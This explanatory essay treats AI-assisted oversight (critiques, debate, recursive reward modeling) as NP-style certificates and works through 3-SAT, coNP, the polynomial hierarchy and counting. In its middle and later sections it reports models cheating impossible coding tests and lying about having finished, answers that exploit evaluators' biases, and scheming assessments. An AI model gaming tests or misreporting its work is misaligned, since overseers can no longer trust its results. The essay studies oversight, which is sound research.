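# One critique as an NP certificate: what complexity theory says about AI-assisted oversight

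## Overseeing AI by checking criticism, and the complexity theory it borrows

An AI system writes a program several thousand lines long, and a person has to decide whether to use it. Reading the whole program would take days. A second AI system reviews it and reports that line 412 fails on an empty list. The person runs the program on an empty list. If it crashes, the person knows the flaw is real without having to understand the rest of the code.

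This arrangement is an example of AI-assisted oversight, in which people use AI systems to help them judge the work of AI systems. The remark about line 412 is a critique, a statement that points to a specific flaw in an answer. The system that produced it is the critic, and the person who checks it is the judge. Researchers often describe such arrangements in the language of computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. The theory precisely defines a kind of short proof that may be very hard to find but is easy to check, and a good critique looks a lot like one. How much the theorems apply to overseeing AI depends on how far this resemblance holds.

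### Why people need help judging

A common way to train an AI system on human judgement is to have people rate its outputs, then train it to produce outputs that earn high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists kinds of work where they often cannot. Machine code is too technical for them to judge, and a corporate network or a folded protein is too complex. When a new gene is introduced into an ecosystem, the effects appear long after the rating is due.

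Missed flaws do more damage in training than in an ordinary inspection, because training pushes the system toward whatever the rater rewards. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warned that a model may learn to give answers that look good to a careless evaluator but are wrong in ways that exploit the evaluator's biases. In their experiment, some participants wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, and others searched the summaries for problems. Searchers without AI help found the planted flaw 27% of the time. They were told to read only as much of the source text as they needed, so haste may explain some of the misses, but the texts were short enough to read in about 15 minutes.

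AI systems now produce work that is much harder to judge than a summary. After OpenAI released a batch of AI-written mathematics, an October 2026 post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two complexity theorists, described most of the papers, and perhaps all, as hard to read even for experts (*AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*).

### Critiques, recursive reward modeling and debate

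Critique assistance is the simplest remedy. Saunders and colleagues trained language models both to answer questions about a text and to criticize the answers. In one example, the task was to describe a story's setting, and the answer placed it in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. A judge can settle this by finding the line in the story that names the king as "Minecraft Steve". The judge never has to trust the critic, since a bad critique wastes only the time it takes to reject it. The method depends on critiques being easier to judge than answers, which Saunders and colleagues name as their key assumption. They give the example of a bug in a program, which is easier to confirm than to find.

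Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, which trains AI systems in stages. A reward model is trained on people's feedback to predict what they would approve of, and its predictions then serve as the training signal in place of a human rater. People first use this method to train an assistant on a task they can judge unaided. That assistant helps them evaluate a second system on a harder task, the second system helps with a third, and so on. Leike and colleagues give the example of training a system to write fantasy novels. Rating a novel means reading all of it, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and track how the characters develop. Most educated people could judge each of those jobs. As these jobs show, the help can take forms other than criticism. The paper left open whether small mistakes by one assistant grow into larger ones in the next system. It also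 warned that if no assistant examines some aspect of the work, the new system could drift in an arbitrary direction there.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out rules for a debate between two AI systems. Both see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument instead of surveying all the reasons for and against each place, and each debater has an incentive to attack the weakest point on the other side. The scheme rests on the claim that "it is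 harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiment can show where the claim is true. A single critique amounts to a debate that stops after one objection, before anyone can criticize the objection.

### Problems whose answers are easy to check

The theory deals with decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions that one can ask of infinitely many inputs, such as "is this number prime?" An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³ for an input of length n. P is the class of decision problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. Theorists use P as a rough stand-in for "feasible", although an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps also runs in polynomial time and would be useless in practice.

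One problem, 3-SAT, can carry the rest of the definitions. Its inputs are logical formulas over variables that are each either true or false. A clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or" (written ∨), and the formula joins its clauses with "and" (written ∧). With ¬ for "not", here is a small one:

(a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬a ∨ c ∨ d) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d)

The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Let a and c be true, and b and d false. The first clause holds because a is true, the second because c is true, and the third because b is false. So the answer for this formula is yes.

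Four variables allow only 16 assignments, few enough to try by hand. Three hundred variables allow 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits. Checking one proposed assignment is still easy, since a formula with a thousand clauses takes only a thousand short look-ups. A satisfying assignment is a certificate, or witness, which is a short string that lets a polynomial-time checker confirm a yes answer. NP is the class of decision problems whose yes answers all have certificates. Formally, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checker V such that the answer for input x is yes exactly when V(x, y) = 1 for some string y of length polynomial in the length of x. 3-SAT is in NP, and every problem in NP can be translated efficiently into it. This makes 3-SAT NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

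A problem in NP has short, checkable proofs for its yes answers, but not necessarily for its no answers. Suppose a formula with 300 variables has no satisfying assignment, and someone wants to prove it. Showing assignments that fail proves little, because another might succeed. Some unsatisfiable formulas have short proofs. For example, if a formula contains all eight clauses made from a, b and c by varying the negations, every setting of those variables makes one of the clauses false, so the formula can't be satisfied. But no known kind of short proof works for every unsatisfiable formula.

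The class coNP contains the decision problems whose no answers have certificates. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is in coNP because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. Software has the same asymmetry. A single input that crashes a program proves that it has a bug, but one correct run is very little evidence that the program works on other inputs.

### Two separations that nobody has proved

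Every problem in P is also in NP and in coNP, because a checker that can solve the problem outright needs no certificate. Whether P and NP are the same class is an open question. If they were, a polynomial-time judge could in principle find checkable flaws without a critic.

AI systems have settled several questions related to P versus NP in the past few months, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still described P versus NP itself as open on December 3, 2026, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). The two closest results do not settle it. In October, OpenAI announced an algorithm for 3-SAT that refutes the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for the problem needs at least 2 to the power cn steps on n variables, for some constant c above zero. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time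 Refutation* (2026) that the new running time has an exponent of about n·log log n/√(log n), which is smaller than cn for large n, but that the running time is still far from polynomial. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that concerns computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), that result does not carry over to ordinary computation.

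*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ. They disagree about how close a proof is. Fortnow does not expect to live to see one "by man or machine". Scott Aaronson, another prominent theorist, wrote in late November that a proof that P and NP differ now felt "not far".

The claim that NP and coNP differ is stronger than the claim that P and NP differ. Swapping the yes and no answers turns any problem in P into another problem in P, so if P equaled NP, NP would equal coNP. A proof that NP and coNP differ would therefore prove that P and NP differ. Neither claim has been proved, so arguments about oversight that need either one rely on a widely held belief.

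### Provers, verifiers and oracles

Babai, Fortnow and Lund trace the idea of NP as a model of efficient proof to Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin in the early 1970s. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) recast this model as an exchange between two machines. A prover with vast computing power looks for a certificate and sends it to a verifier, which has only polynomial time to check it.

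They wanted such a system to meet two conditions, now called completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim. It holds for 3-SAT because every satisfiable formula has a satisfying assignment for the prover to send. Soundness means that no prover, however clever or dishonest, can get the verifier to accept a false claim. It also holds for 3-SAT, because any assignment for an unsatisfiable formula leaves at least one clause false, and the verifier will find that clause. Soundness makes the theory attractive to people who worry about AI because it protects the verifier without any assumption about the prover's motives.

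Goldwasser and colleagues then went beyond NP. They wrote that certificates capture proofs that can be "written down in a book", and they wanted to capture those that can be "explained in class", where the listener asks questions. In their interactive proofs, the verifier tosses coins to choose its questions, and soundness allows a very small probability of error. The same year, Babai (1985), in *Trading Group Theory for Randomness*, introduced the closely related Arthur–Merlin game, in which the prover Merlin sees the verifier Arthur's coin tosses.

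The theory also makes frequent use of oracles. An oracle is a black box that answers any query of a certain kind in a single step. An oracle for 3-SAT, for instance, would tell whether a formula is satisfiable. Theorists attach oracles to their machines to see which results still hold when every machine gains the same new ability. P and NP are equal with some oracles and different with others. In work on oversight, the oracle usually stands for human judgement. Nobody can write down an algorithm that decides whether a summary is fair, but a person can answer the question, and the theory can treat that answer as the oracle's reply.

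### From proof systems to AI oversight

Irving and colleagues applied complexity theory to AI oversight in 2018. They modeled the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, H, and asked which questions different kinds of training could answer. Those questions form the class P if H has to answer them itself, and NP if an AI system proposes an answer and H only checks it. Longer debates correspond to successively larger classes in the polynomial hierarchy. Leike and colleagues adopted the analogy later that year for recursive reward modeling and credited it to Irving and colleagues.

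Saunders and colleagues applied it to critiques in 2022, with 3-SAT as one of their test tasks. The critic received a formula and an assignment that did not satisfy it, and had to name a false clause. In the small formula above, setting a to true and every other variable to false makes the second clause false, which is easy to check. A judge could have found this error without help by checking each clause. The critic is more useful when the answer under review is "this formula has no satisfying assignment", because the critique can then be a satisfying assignment that the judge had no feasible way to find.

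Irving and colleagues cautioned that their complexity arguments were "analogies only", and did not expect practical machine learning to achieve everything the theory allows. The simplest version of the analogy assumes a critic with unlimited computing power, which finds a flaw whenever one exists, and a judge who never rejects a valid critique or accepts a false one. It also assumes that the judge uses no randomness, and so cannot ask the random questions that let the proof systems of 1985 do more than check certificates.

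## Why one checked critique works like an NP certificate

An idealized judge applies the same rules every time and never errs, so we can treat it as a procedure V that takes a question q, an answer a and a critique c. V(q, a, c) is 1 if the judge confirms that c identifies a real flaw in a, and 0 otherwise. V must finish in time polynomial in the combined length of q and a, and c can be no longer than some fixed polynomial in that length. Without the limit on c, a critic could submit an objection too long for the judge to read in the time allowed.

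In the program review, q is the description of what the program should do, a is the program, and c is the remark that line 412 fails on an empty list. V runs the program on an empty list and looks at the result. As far as this judge can establish, the answer is flawed exactly when

there exists a short c with V(q, a, c) = 1.

This matches the definition of NP, with the pair (q, a) as the input, V as the checker and c as the certificate, so "Does answer a have a provable flaw?" is a question in NP. The claim that a has no provable flaw is a coNP statement, because it means that V(q, a, c) = 0 for every short c. A single critique can refute this claim if it is valid, but cannot establish it.

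The critic acts as the prover, trying to prove that the answer is wrong. Completeness means that every flawed answer has at least one critique that V confirms. Soundness means that V never confirms a critique of a correct answer.

Saunders and colleagues trained their models on tasks with the same structure. In the helpfulness task, a model receives a question, an answer and a critique, and decides whether the critique is valid, as V does. In the critiqueability task, it receives only the question and the answer and decides whether the answer contains flaws, which is the NP question. In the critique task, it writes c. Saunders and colleagues hoped that a model could produce a concrete critique of every critiqueable answer, so they treated completeness as a goal rather than an assumption.

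*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test AI systems on problems too hard for people to grade, and its scheme comes even closer to the formal definition. One system answers a mathematics question, another attacks the answer, and a judge rules only on the specific error alleged. The judge works within a fixed budget instead of polynomial time and can uphold the critique, reject it or leave it unresolved. The paper calls a domain "witness-admitting" if wrong answers have evidence against them that a judge can check from a short excerpt. Some domains, including those where evaluation is subjective, lack this property.

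### Proving a flaw and proving correctness

V does not take a critique's author as an input, so it returns the same verdict whether the critique comes from a trusted colleague, a rival AI system or the system that wrote the answer. Saunders and colleagues used one model to write both the answers and the critiques. They noted that a critic can "try out" critiques it has little confidence in, because the human check filters out the bad ones.

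This protection disappears if the judge takes the critic's word. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested AI judges on code and logic problems. A critic helped when it was both better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and treated by the judge as a source of claims to check. In two pairings of models where debate made no difference, the judges checked far less after a critic had spoken.

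A list of critiques adds nothing new in theory. If a critic submits eight, the judge can run V on each and declare the answer flawed if any of them passes. The list is then a certificate for the same NP statement, only eight times as long. In practice a list can help a great deal, because a real critic's first attempt may fail. When Saunders and colleagues had people use critiques to choose the better of two answers, people who saw eight critiques of each answer chose better than people who saw only one, even when a model had picked that one as the best of eight.

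If the critic finds nothing, the judge has no proof that no valid critique exists. That is a coNP statement about every possible critique, and the critic has tried only some of them. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of economic theory research with AI agents, acknowledges this limit in its own method, in which one AI system tries to break claims that another has proposed. A verifier that fails to break a claim "only fails to refute it on the attempts made". If both systems rely on the same flawed lemma, the verifier misses the error. When a strong critic searches for a long time and finds nothing, that is still evidence that the claim is correct, and better evidence than a short search by a weak critic.

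Marro and colleagues build this limit into their definition of a good answer. They count an answer as "critique-resilient" if a given set of critics produces no critique that the judge upholds within the budget. A stronger critic could overturn that status later. Their rules also let a critic object that an answer leaves out steps the judge would need to check it, which puts some of the burden of proof on the answering system.

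For some tasks, the answering system can carry that burden completely. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) recounts how, around 1995, the developers of a software library rewrote its algorithms so that each one returns a certificate with its output. One of these algorithms finds the largest matching in a network, which is the largest set of links in which no two share a node. A critique of a proposed matching would be a larger matching. Along with its answer, the program returns an odd-set cover, a labeling of the nodes which proves that no larger matching exists. *GraphTrials* (2024) writes such a check in general form as W(x, y, w), which is true when the witness w shows that y is the right output for input x. W takes the same kinds of input as V, but it confirms that an answer is right. Where a task allows such proofs, a judge does better to ask for one than to wait until critics have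 no more objections.

No such scheme can cover every task unless NP equals coNP, which few theorists expect. The answer "this formula has no satisfying assignment" has no valid critique exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, so short proofs for every correct answer of this kind would give short proofs for every yes answer to every problem in coNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the chance that P and NP differ at 96%. The claim that NP and coNP differ is stronger, so it can be no more likely.

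*FindTheFlaws* (2025) presents solutions with annotated errors for research on oversight. It starts from a looser form of the asymmetry, the hypothesis that in many domains it is easier to identify flaws in wrong statements than to verify correct ones. Complexity theory supports the narrower claim that a flaw can have a short proof for problems where correctness has none. The flaw may still be very hard to find.

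### A formula with 1,000 clauses

Suppose q is a 3-SAT formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses, a is an assignment that supposedly satisfies it, and exactly one clause is false. The critic's entire message is "clause 617". The judge turns to that clause and finds

(¬x₁₂ ∨ x₈₈ ∨ ¬x₂₄₀).

The judge only has to look up three variables in the assignment, where x₁₂ is true, x₈₈ is false and x₂₄₀ is true. These values make all three literals (the variables or negated variables in a clause) false, so the clause is false and the assignment fails.

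A judge working alone who checks the clauses in order reaches the false one after about 500 clauses on average, if it is equally likely to be anywhere. Random spot checks are no faster. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyze a similar case, in which an organizer tests a conference schedule against one of J requirements, chosen at random. If the schedule contains a conflict, the test exposes it with probability at least 1/J. For the formula, a random check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false clause, and the judge would have to check 950 different clauses for a 95% chance. The critic helps less when the assignment is very bad. If the variables are set at random, each clause is false with probability 1/8, so about 125 clauses are false and the judge soon finds one.

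Even so, the judge could have checked all 1,000 clauses with at most 3,000 look-ups. Deciding whether an assignment makes some clause false takes only polynomial time, so the problem is in P. The critique saved the judge work, but it did not let the judge solve a new class of problems. By checking every clause, the judge would also learn when an assignment is correct, which no critique can show.

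A judge doesn't need a critic to supply a very short critique, because it can try every possible one. For example, a number from 1 to 1,000 fits in 10 bits, and the judge can try every value. In general, if c is no longer than a constant times the logarithm of the input's length, the number of possible critiques is polynomial in that length, and the judge can run V on all of them.

If the answer is instead "there is no satisfying assignment", a critique is a satisfying assignment, which takes 300 bits to write down. The judge can still check it with at most 3,000 look-ups but cannot try all 2³⁰⁰ possible assignments, so here the critic does more than save the judge work.

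Sudoku, which Basu and Sabin use to explain P versus NP, has the same two cases. If someone hands in a completed grid, the critique "row 4 has two sevens" saves the judge a few seconds. If someone claims that a puzzle has no solution, the critique is a solution, which can be hard to find.

### How often critiques only save labor

Saunders and colleagues used four synthetic tasks, and the critiques in all four resemble "clause 617". For adding two six-digit numbers, a critique named a wrong digit and gave the right one. For alphabetizing words, it named two neighboring words in the wrong order, or a word that was missing or extra. For a set of multiple-choice questions about a passage, it named a wrong choice and the correct one. The fourth task was 3-SAT. In all four tasks, a patient judge could check every possible critique.

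Critiques of summaries are harder to classify, because nobody can list every possible objection to a text. Most of the model's critiques pointed out something the summary had left out. A person who read the source closely could have noticed that too, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that the task was not very hard for people. The critiques still raised the share of planted flaws that people found from 27% to 45%.

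Careful reading will find some errors in mathematics and software but may miss others. Marro and colleagues' examples of checkable evidence include an algebra mistake in a particular step, an internal contradiction, a counterexample to a lemma and a failing test case. A judge who reads every step will reach the algebra mistake. A contradiction between two lines is more tedious to find, since an answer of 1,000 lines contains 499,500 pairs, but the number of pairs still grows only polynomially with the answer's length. A counterexample or a failing input may appear nowhere in the answer, so the critic has to pick it from a range of possibilities that can be exponentially large. An empty list is an obvious input to try on a program, but a crash that requires one particular string of 40 characters is much harder to find by chance.

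These examples suggest that many of the critiques people receive from AI systems only save labor. That can matter a great deal, because a task that is easy in complexity theory can take a person all day. At five seconds per clause, a critique that points to clause 617 of 1,000 cuts the checking time from 83 minutes to five seconds. Zhang and colleagues add that people also have limited attention and expertise. A reviewer can easily compare two entries in a schedule but may be unable to check a long proof in one pass.

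*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures this kind of saving by counting how many times a judge has to consult the debate transcript. In its main construction, one debater writes out a computation step by step, the other points to an alleged error, and the judge checks only that spot. The number of look-ups grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

A small change to the task can also leave a critique with no short proof. Suppose an AI system has set only some of the variables, and the critic objects that the system's last choice was a mistake because no setting of the remaining variables will work. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that checking this objection is coNP-complete for logical circuits, a setting closely related to 3-SAT.

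### Level one or level two

NP is the first level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes in which each level adds one more alternation of "there exists" and "for all". A critique that works as an NP certificate belongs on that level if the answer it criticizes is already fixed. Irving and colleagues and Saunders and colleagues both place judging with the help of critiques on the second level, because they count giving the answer as a move, as well as giving the critique.

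In the derivation of V, somebody had already supplied the answer, and the only thing left to find was a critique. When people train an AI system, the system also chooses the answer. The question becomes whether q has any answer without a valid critique:

there exists an a such that, for every short c, V(q, a, c) = 0.

Statements of this form define the class Σ₂P, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Choosing the answer adds the extra level in each row below.

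| | Answer already given | AI system chooses the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge works alone | P, level 0 | NP, level 1 |
| Judge checks a critique | NP, level 1 | Σ₂P, level 2 |

A small formula illustrates the bottom row. The answer is a value for x, the critique is a value for y, and the critique is valid if the two values make the formula false. For (x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y), the answer x = true has no valid critique, because both clauses hold whatever y is. The critic can refute x = false by setting y to false, which makes the first clause false. For (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y), the critic can refute either answer by giving y the same value as x. With 150 variables on each side, deciding whether a particular answer has a valid critique is a problem in NP, while deciding whether some answer has no valid critique is a problem in Σ₂P.

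Irving and colleagues count the answer as a move. In their table, step 0 is the judge's own answer, H(q). At step 1 the judge checks an AI system's answer x, written ∃x H(q, x), where ∃ means "there exists". At step 2 a second system replies with y, which gives ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∀ means "for all". Step 2 is the formula above if x is the answer, y is the critique, and H accepts whenever V rejects the critique. In their introduction, they call the same arrangement "a third level of difficulty" because there they count P as the first level.

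Saunders and colleagues, in an appendix on the analogy, sort training methods by the human feedback each one requires:

- **Level 0:** In behavioral cloning, a model imitates answers that people write. In iterative refinement, people edit the model's answers. Either way, people have to produce the good answer themselves.
- **Level 1:** People rate answers without help, and the model learns to give answers in which they find no flaws.
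- **Level 2:** In two-step debate, people evaluate only critiques, and the model learns to give answers that have no critique people would judge valid. In two-step recursive reward modeling, people evaluate critiques in order to train a critic, then rate answers with its help.

Unassisted rating is on level 1 because the answer is the certificate and the rater checks it. The ranking therefore agrees with Irving and colleagues' ranking, and both are consistent with treating a single critique as an NP certificate.

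At the second level, the judge must trust the critic in one respect. In the simple two-step debate that Saunders and colleagues describe, the judge sees one critique and accepts the answer if that critique fails. This is safe only if the critic would have found a valid critique whenever one existed. The judge can check the critique it is shown, but must rely on the critic to conclude that no valid one exists. The theory guarantees that the critic is reliable by giving it unlimited computing power and an incentive to win. Recursive reward modeling needs the same guarantee because the assistant stands in for an NP oracle, which must be right both when a valid critique exists and when none does.

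Saunders and colleagues tested this idea on pairs of honest and misleading summaries, with a trained model instead of a human checking the critiques. Choosing the best critique from a larger set improved the results. But the method never distinguished honest from misleading summaries as well as a model that assessed the summaries directly. The researchers cautioned that the model checking the critiques may have favored nitpicks over serious objections.

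Adding a critic also does not move every task to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. When the answer is a proposed assignment and each critique is a clause number, the judge can check the "for every c" condition by going through all 1,000 clauses. An assignment with no valid critique exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so deciding whether there is one is an NP question. A critic can take the judge beyond NP only when there are too many possible critiques for the judge to try them all.

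## Which flaws a single critique can prove

Even a critic that finds every flaw will sometimes have no short proof to show the judge. Whether it has one depends on the flaw's logical form, meaning what has to be true for the answer to be wrong. A critic can point to a false clause, but it has no single thing to point to when the flaw is that no assignment satisfies a formula.

Saunders and colleagues do not sort flaws by logical form. Their examples are mostly local errors, plus a few flaws that people can recognize but not explain. The classes in between are inferred by applying the definitions of NP, coNP and the polynomial hierarchy to the judge V.

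### Local flaws

A flaw is local if the judge can confirm it by looking at one spot or running one test. In one of Saunders and colleagues' addition problems, the proposed answer to 505,579 + 900,050 is 1,505,629, and the critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. The judge can confirm this by adding 5 and 9 and checking that nothing carries over from the column to the right. A misquotation is also local, because the judge can open the source at the page the critic names. A crash is local because the judge can run the program on the input the critic supplies.

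A program that hangs is a borderline case. Waiting an hour doesn't prove to the judge that the program will never finish. But if the specification requires a result within ten seconds, the flaw becomes local, because the judge can confirm it by waiting ten seconds.

An omission leaves no faulty passage in the answer, so the critic points to a sentence in the source and the judge checks whether the summary includes its content. This check is quick in Saunders and colleagues' experiment, where summaries were at most a paragraph long. It doesn't settle whether the missing fact matters, which people often disagree about. When labelers ranked critiques by helpfulness, they agreed only about 75% of the time.

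### Claims that something exists

Computational Complexity explains P versus NP with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Suppose an AI system falsely claims that such a group exists, without naming its members. The claim is wrong because every group of 300 includes at least two people who are not friends. Calling an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable is the same kind of error. Flaws of this kind are coNP facts, and if NP and coNP differ, some of them have no short proof.

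Their proofs can still be much shorter than a list of every assignment. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that, like OpenAI's from the same month, runs faster than the exponential-time hypothesis allowed. A full record of its run on an unsatisfiable formula proves the formula unsatisfiable, since a checker can verify each step. But no known algorithm keeps such records to polynomial length, and one that did would prove that P equals NP.

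A better remedy is to require the AI system to name its 300 people as part of its answer, so that any wrong answer has a local flaw. The group contains 44,850 pairs, and the critic names one pair who are not friends. If the system names nobody, the critic points out that the list is missing. Saunders and colleagues' 3-SAT task has a similar requirement. Every formula is satisfiable, and the model has to produce a satisfying assignment, so a wrong answer always leaves at least one clause false.

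A strict rule of this kind would reject some answers that are true and well supported. In a town of 400 people, at least two must share a birthday, because there are only 366 possible birthdays. That argument is a valid certificate even though it doesn't identify anyone. The rule should therefore accept any evidence the judge can check, not only examples.

The same remedy works for claims about texts. Saunders and colleagues' labelers typically included a question about a topic the passage did not cover, so the right summary was empty. If a model writes a summary anyway, the judge has to read the whole passage to be sure nothing in it supports the summary. If the model has to quote its source, the judge only has to look up the quotation. With short passages, this mainly saves time. When Saunders and colleagues added supporting quotations to their model's critiques, labelers finished a little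 under a minute sooner but found no more flaws.

### A weakness that no patch repairs

Suppose an AI system designs the defenses of a computer network and claims that every weakness in them has a patch. The claim is false if

there exists a weakness w such that, for every patch p, p fails to repair w.

The claim that some weakness w survives every patch has the form that defines Σ₂P, provided the judge can quickly test one patch against one weakness. The critic can name w, but must also show that every patch fails to fix it. If a patch turns each of 150 settings on or off, there are 2¹⁵⁰ patches, and the critic has no short way to show this. If the network allows only 20 configurations, the judge can try each one, so the critic only has to name w and the flaw is local.

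The designer can make the claim easier to attack by supplying a repair rule, a quick procedure that takes any weakness and returns a patch. A single weakness that the rule fails to repair then refutes the answer. As before, the designer is asked for a witness, but here the witness is a procedure.

A short rule will not always exist. If every true claim of the form "for every w there exists a p" had one, each such claim would be equivalent to "there exists a rule that works for every w". The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level, which most theorists do not expect. Without a rule, the designer can still answer the critic with a patch for w, but this makes the exchange a longer debate.

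### How often something fails

One crash refutes the claim that a program never crashes, but not the claim that it crashes on fewer than 1% of its inputs.

A critic can refute the claim that a formula has at most five satisfying assignments by listing six different ones. This method is impractical when the count is large. To refute the claim that at most 1% of all assignments to 300 variables satisfy the formula, the critic would have to list more than 2²⁹³ satisfying assignments.

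Many claims about AI systems concern rates. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites two from developers' tests on impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. If a developer had claimed a cheating rate of 5%, one transcript of the model cheating would have been consistent with that claim. A judge can estimate the rate by picking test cases at random, but V is deterministic and can't sample this way.

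Most theorists believe that exact counting is harder than any problem in the polynomial hierarchy. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting certificates, such as counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. Counting can be hard even when finding one certificate is easy. For example, a fast algorithm can match n workers to n jobs so that each worker gets a job they can do, but counting all such matchings is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in #P. This count is the permanent of a table of zeros and ones, and Computational Complexity credits Leslie Valiant with proving that computing it is #P-complete.

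Seinosuke Toda proved that a polynomial-time machine with an oracle for counting can solve every problem in the hierarchy. If an oracle from some fixed level were enough to do exact counting, it would therefore be enough for every higher level too, and the hierarchy would stop growing just above that level. Most theorists expect the hierarchy to grow forever, so they expect counting to lie above all of it. Counting is still within PSPACE, because a machine can try the assignments one at a time and store only a running total.

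No one has proved any of these separations. The November proofs of VP ≠ VNP also concern the permanent, but we still don't know whether ordinary algorithms can compute #P functions in polynomial time.

Toda's theorem also applies to the less precise question of whether a program with a fixed time limit crashes on more than half of its inputs. A critic who wants to prove a rate is therefore no better off if the judge asks only whether the rate exceeds a threshold instead of asking for the exact number.

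### Weak evidence, correlated evidence and intuition

An answer can be wrong even when every part of it is right. Bowkis and colleagues of the UK's AI Security Institute describe a case from the assessment of AI systems. AI agents write ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not "scheming" (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Someone then has to combine the ten papers into one probability.

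Suppose the odds that the model is safe start out even, and each of ten papers alone would double them. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1. But the papers may agree only because they all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. In that case, the ten together justify only one doubling, so the odds are 2 to 1 and the model has a one in three chance of scheming. The 1,024 to 1 figure can therefore be badly wrong even if no paper contains an error.

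Bowkis and colleagues do not discuss certificates, but a single critique can prove only part of the flaw in their example. Once a critic has noticed the shared theory, "all ten papers assume this" is a local critique, which the judge can check by finding the assumption in the papers. This refutes the claim that the papers are independent, but it does not establish the right odds, which depend on how likely the theory is to be false and how strong the evidence from each paper would be without it.

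Other dependencies are harder to show. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. For example, if you toss two coins and lay a third heads up when they match and tails up when they don't, any two of the three are independent, but any two determine the third. Ten papers form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more. Even if a critic names the right group, the judge may be unable to confirm the dependence by reading the papers, because it concerns how they would go wrong under conditions that have not arisen yet. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, a new model learns to interfere with its own training, and every paper that had ruled this out fails at once.

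One suggestion is to borrow tools from fields that already face this problem, such as Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another. A critic can point to a missing link in the diagram, but the final probability can still be hard to check. For example, a network's inputs could be 300 fair coin flips, and its conclusion could be that those flips satisfy a 3-SAT formula. The probability of the conclusion is then the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2³⁰⁰, so computing it exactly requires counting those assignments. For ten papers, a computer can do the sum at once, and the main difficulty is knowing whether the diagram is right.

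Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and recursive reward modeling do not solve this, because both assume that the parts of a judgement are easy to recombine. Debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, which one false step is enough to defeat, but an assessment built from many uncertain findings may have no false step. Asking an AI agent to pick the few papers that matter most would make the findings easier to combine, but the judge would then have to trust the agent's choice.

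Intuition raises a related problem. Saunders and colleagues point out that people easily tell cats from dogs but struggle to explain why a certain photo of a cat does not show a dog. A judge who can see the photo needs no explanation, since V can include looking at it. The problem arises when the critic has an intuition that the judge lacks. For example, a neural network might learn to recognize faulty research from thousands of faint cues. A judge could check every multiplication the network performs and so prove that its output is "faulty", without showing whether the research is actually faulty.

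Some of the cues a model uses to score summaries may not be flaws. Saunders and colleagues suspect that a model could recognize a writer's style and score the summary lower because that writer tends to make mistakes. The score might be accurate, but the model would still have no specific error to point to.

### When the judge sees no convincing critique

A judge who receives no convincing critique of a flawed answer cannot tell whether the flaw has no short certificate, the critic missed the certificate, or the critic found it but the judge could not follow it. Only the first is a limit of the NP form itself. A longer search could find a missed certificate, and more training could help the judge follow a difficult one.

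In Saunders and colleagues' 3-SAT task, every wrong answer contains a false clause, but the critic sometimes failed to find one. The model chose better between two assignments when it scored them directly than when it wrote critiques for a perfect checker to test, so it evidently detected signs of errors it could not locate. People miss certificates too. Labelers found something to criticize in 54% of the model's summaries without help and in 78% with the model's critiques, though many of the additional flaws were minor.

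A flaw can have a certificate that no one has noticed. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that no person knows about. A model trained on people's labels of secure and insecure code would learn to overlook it, but a critic trained to predict what a person could verify might still point it out. They acknowledge, however, that a model might detect a vulnerability it cannot explain to people.

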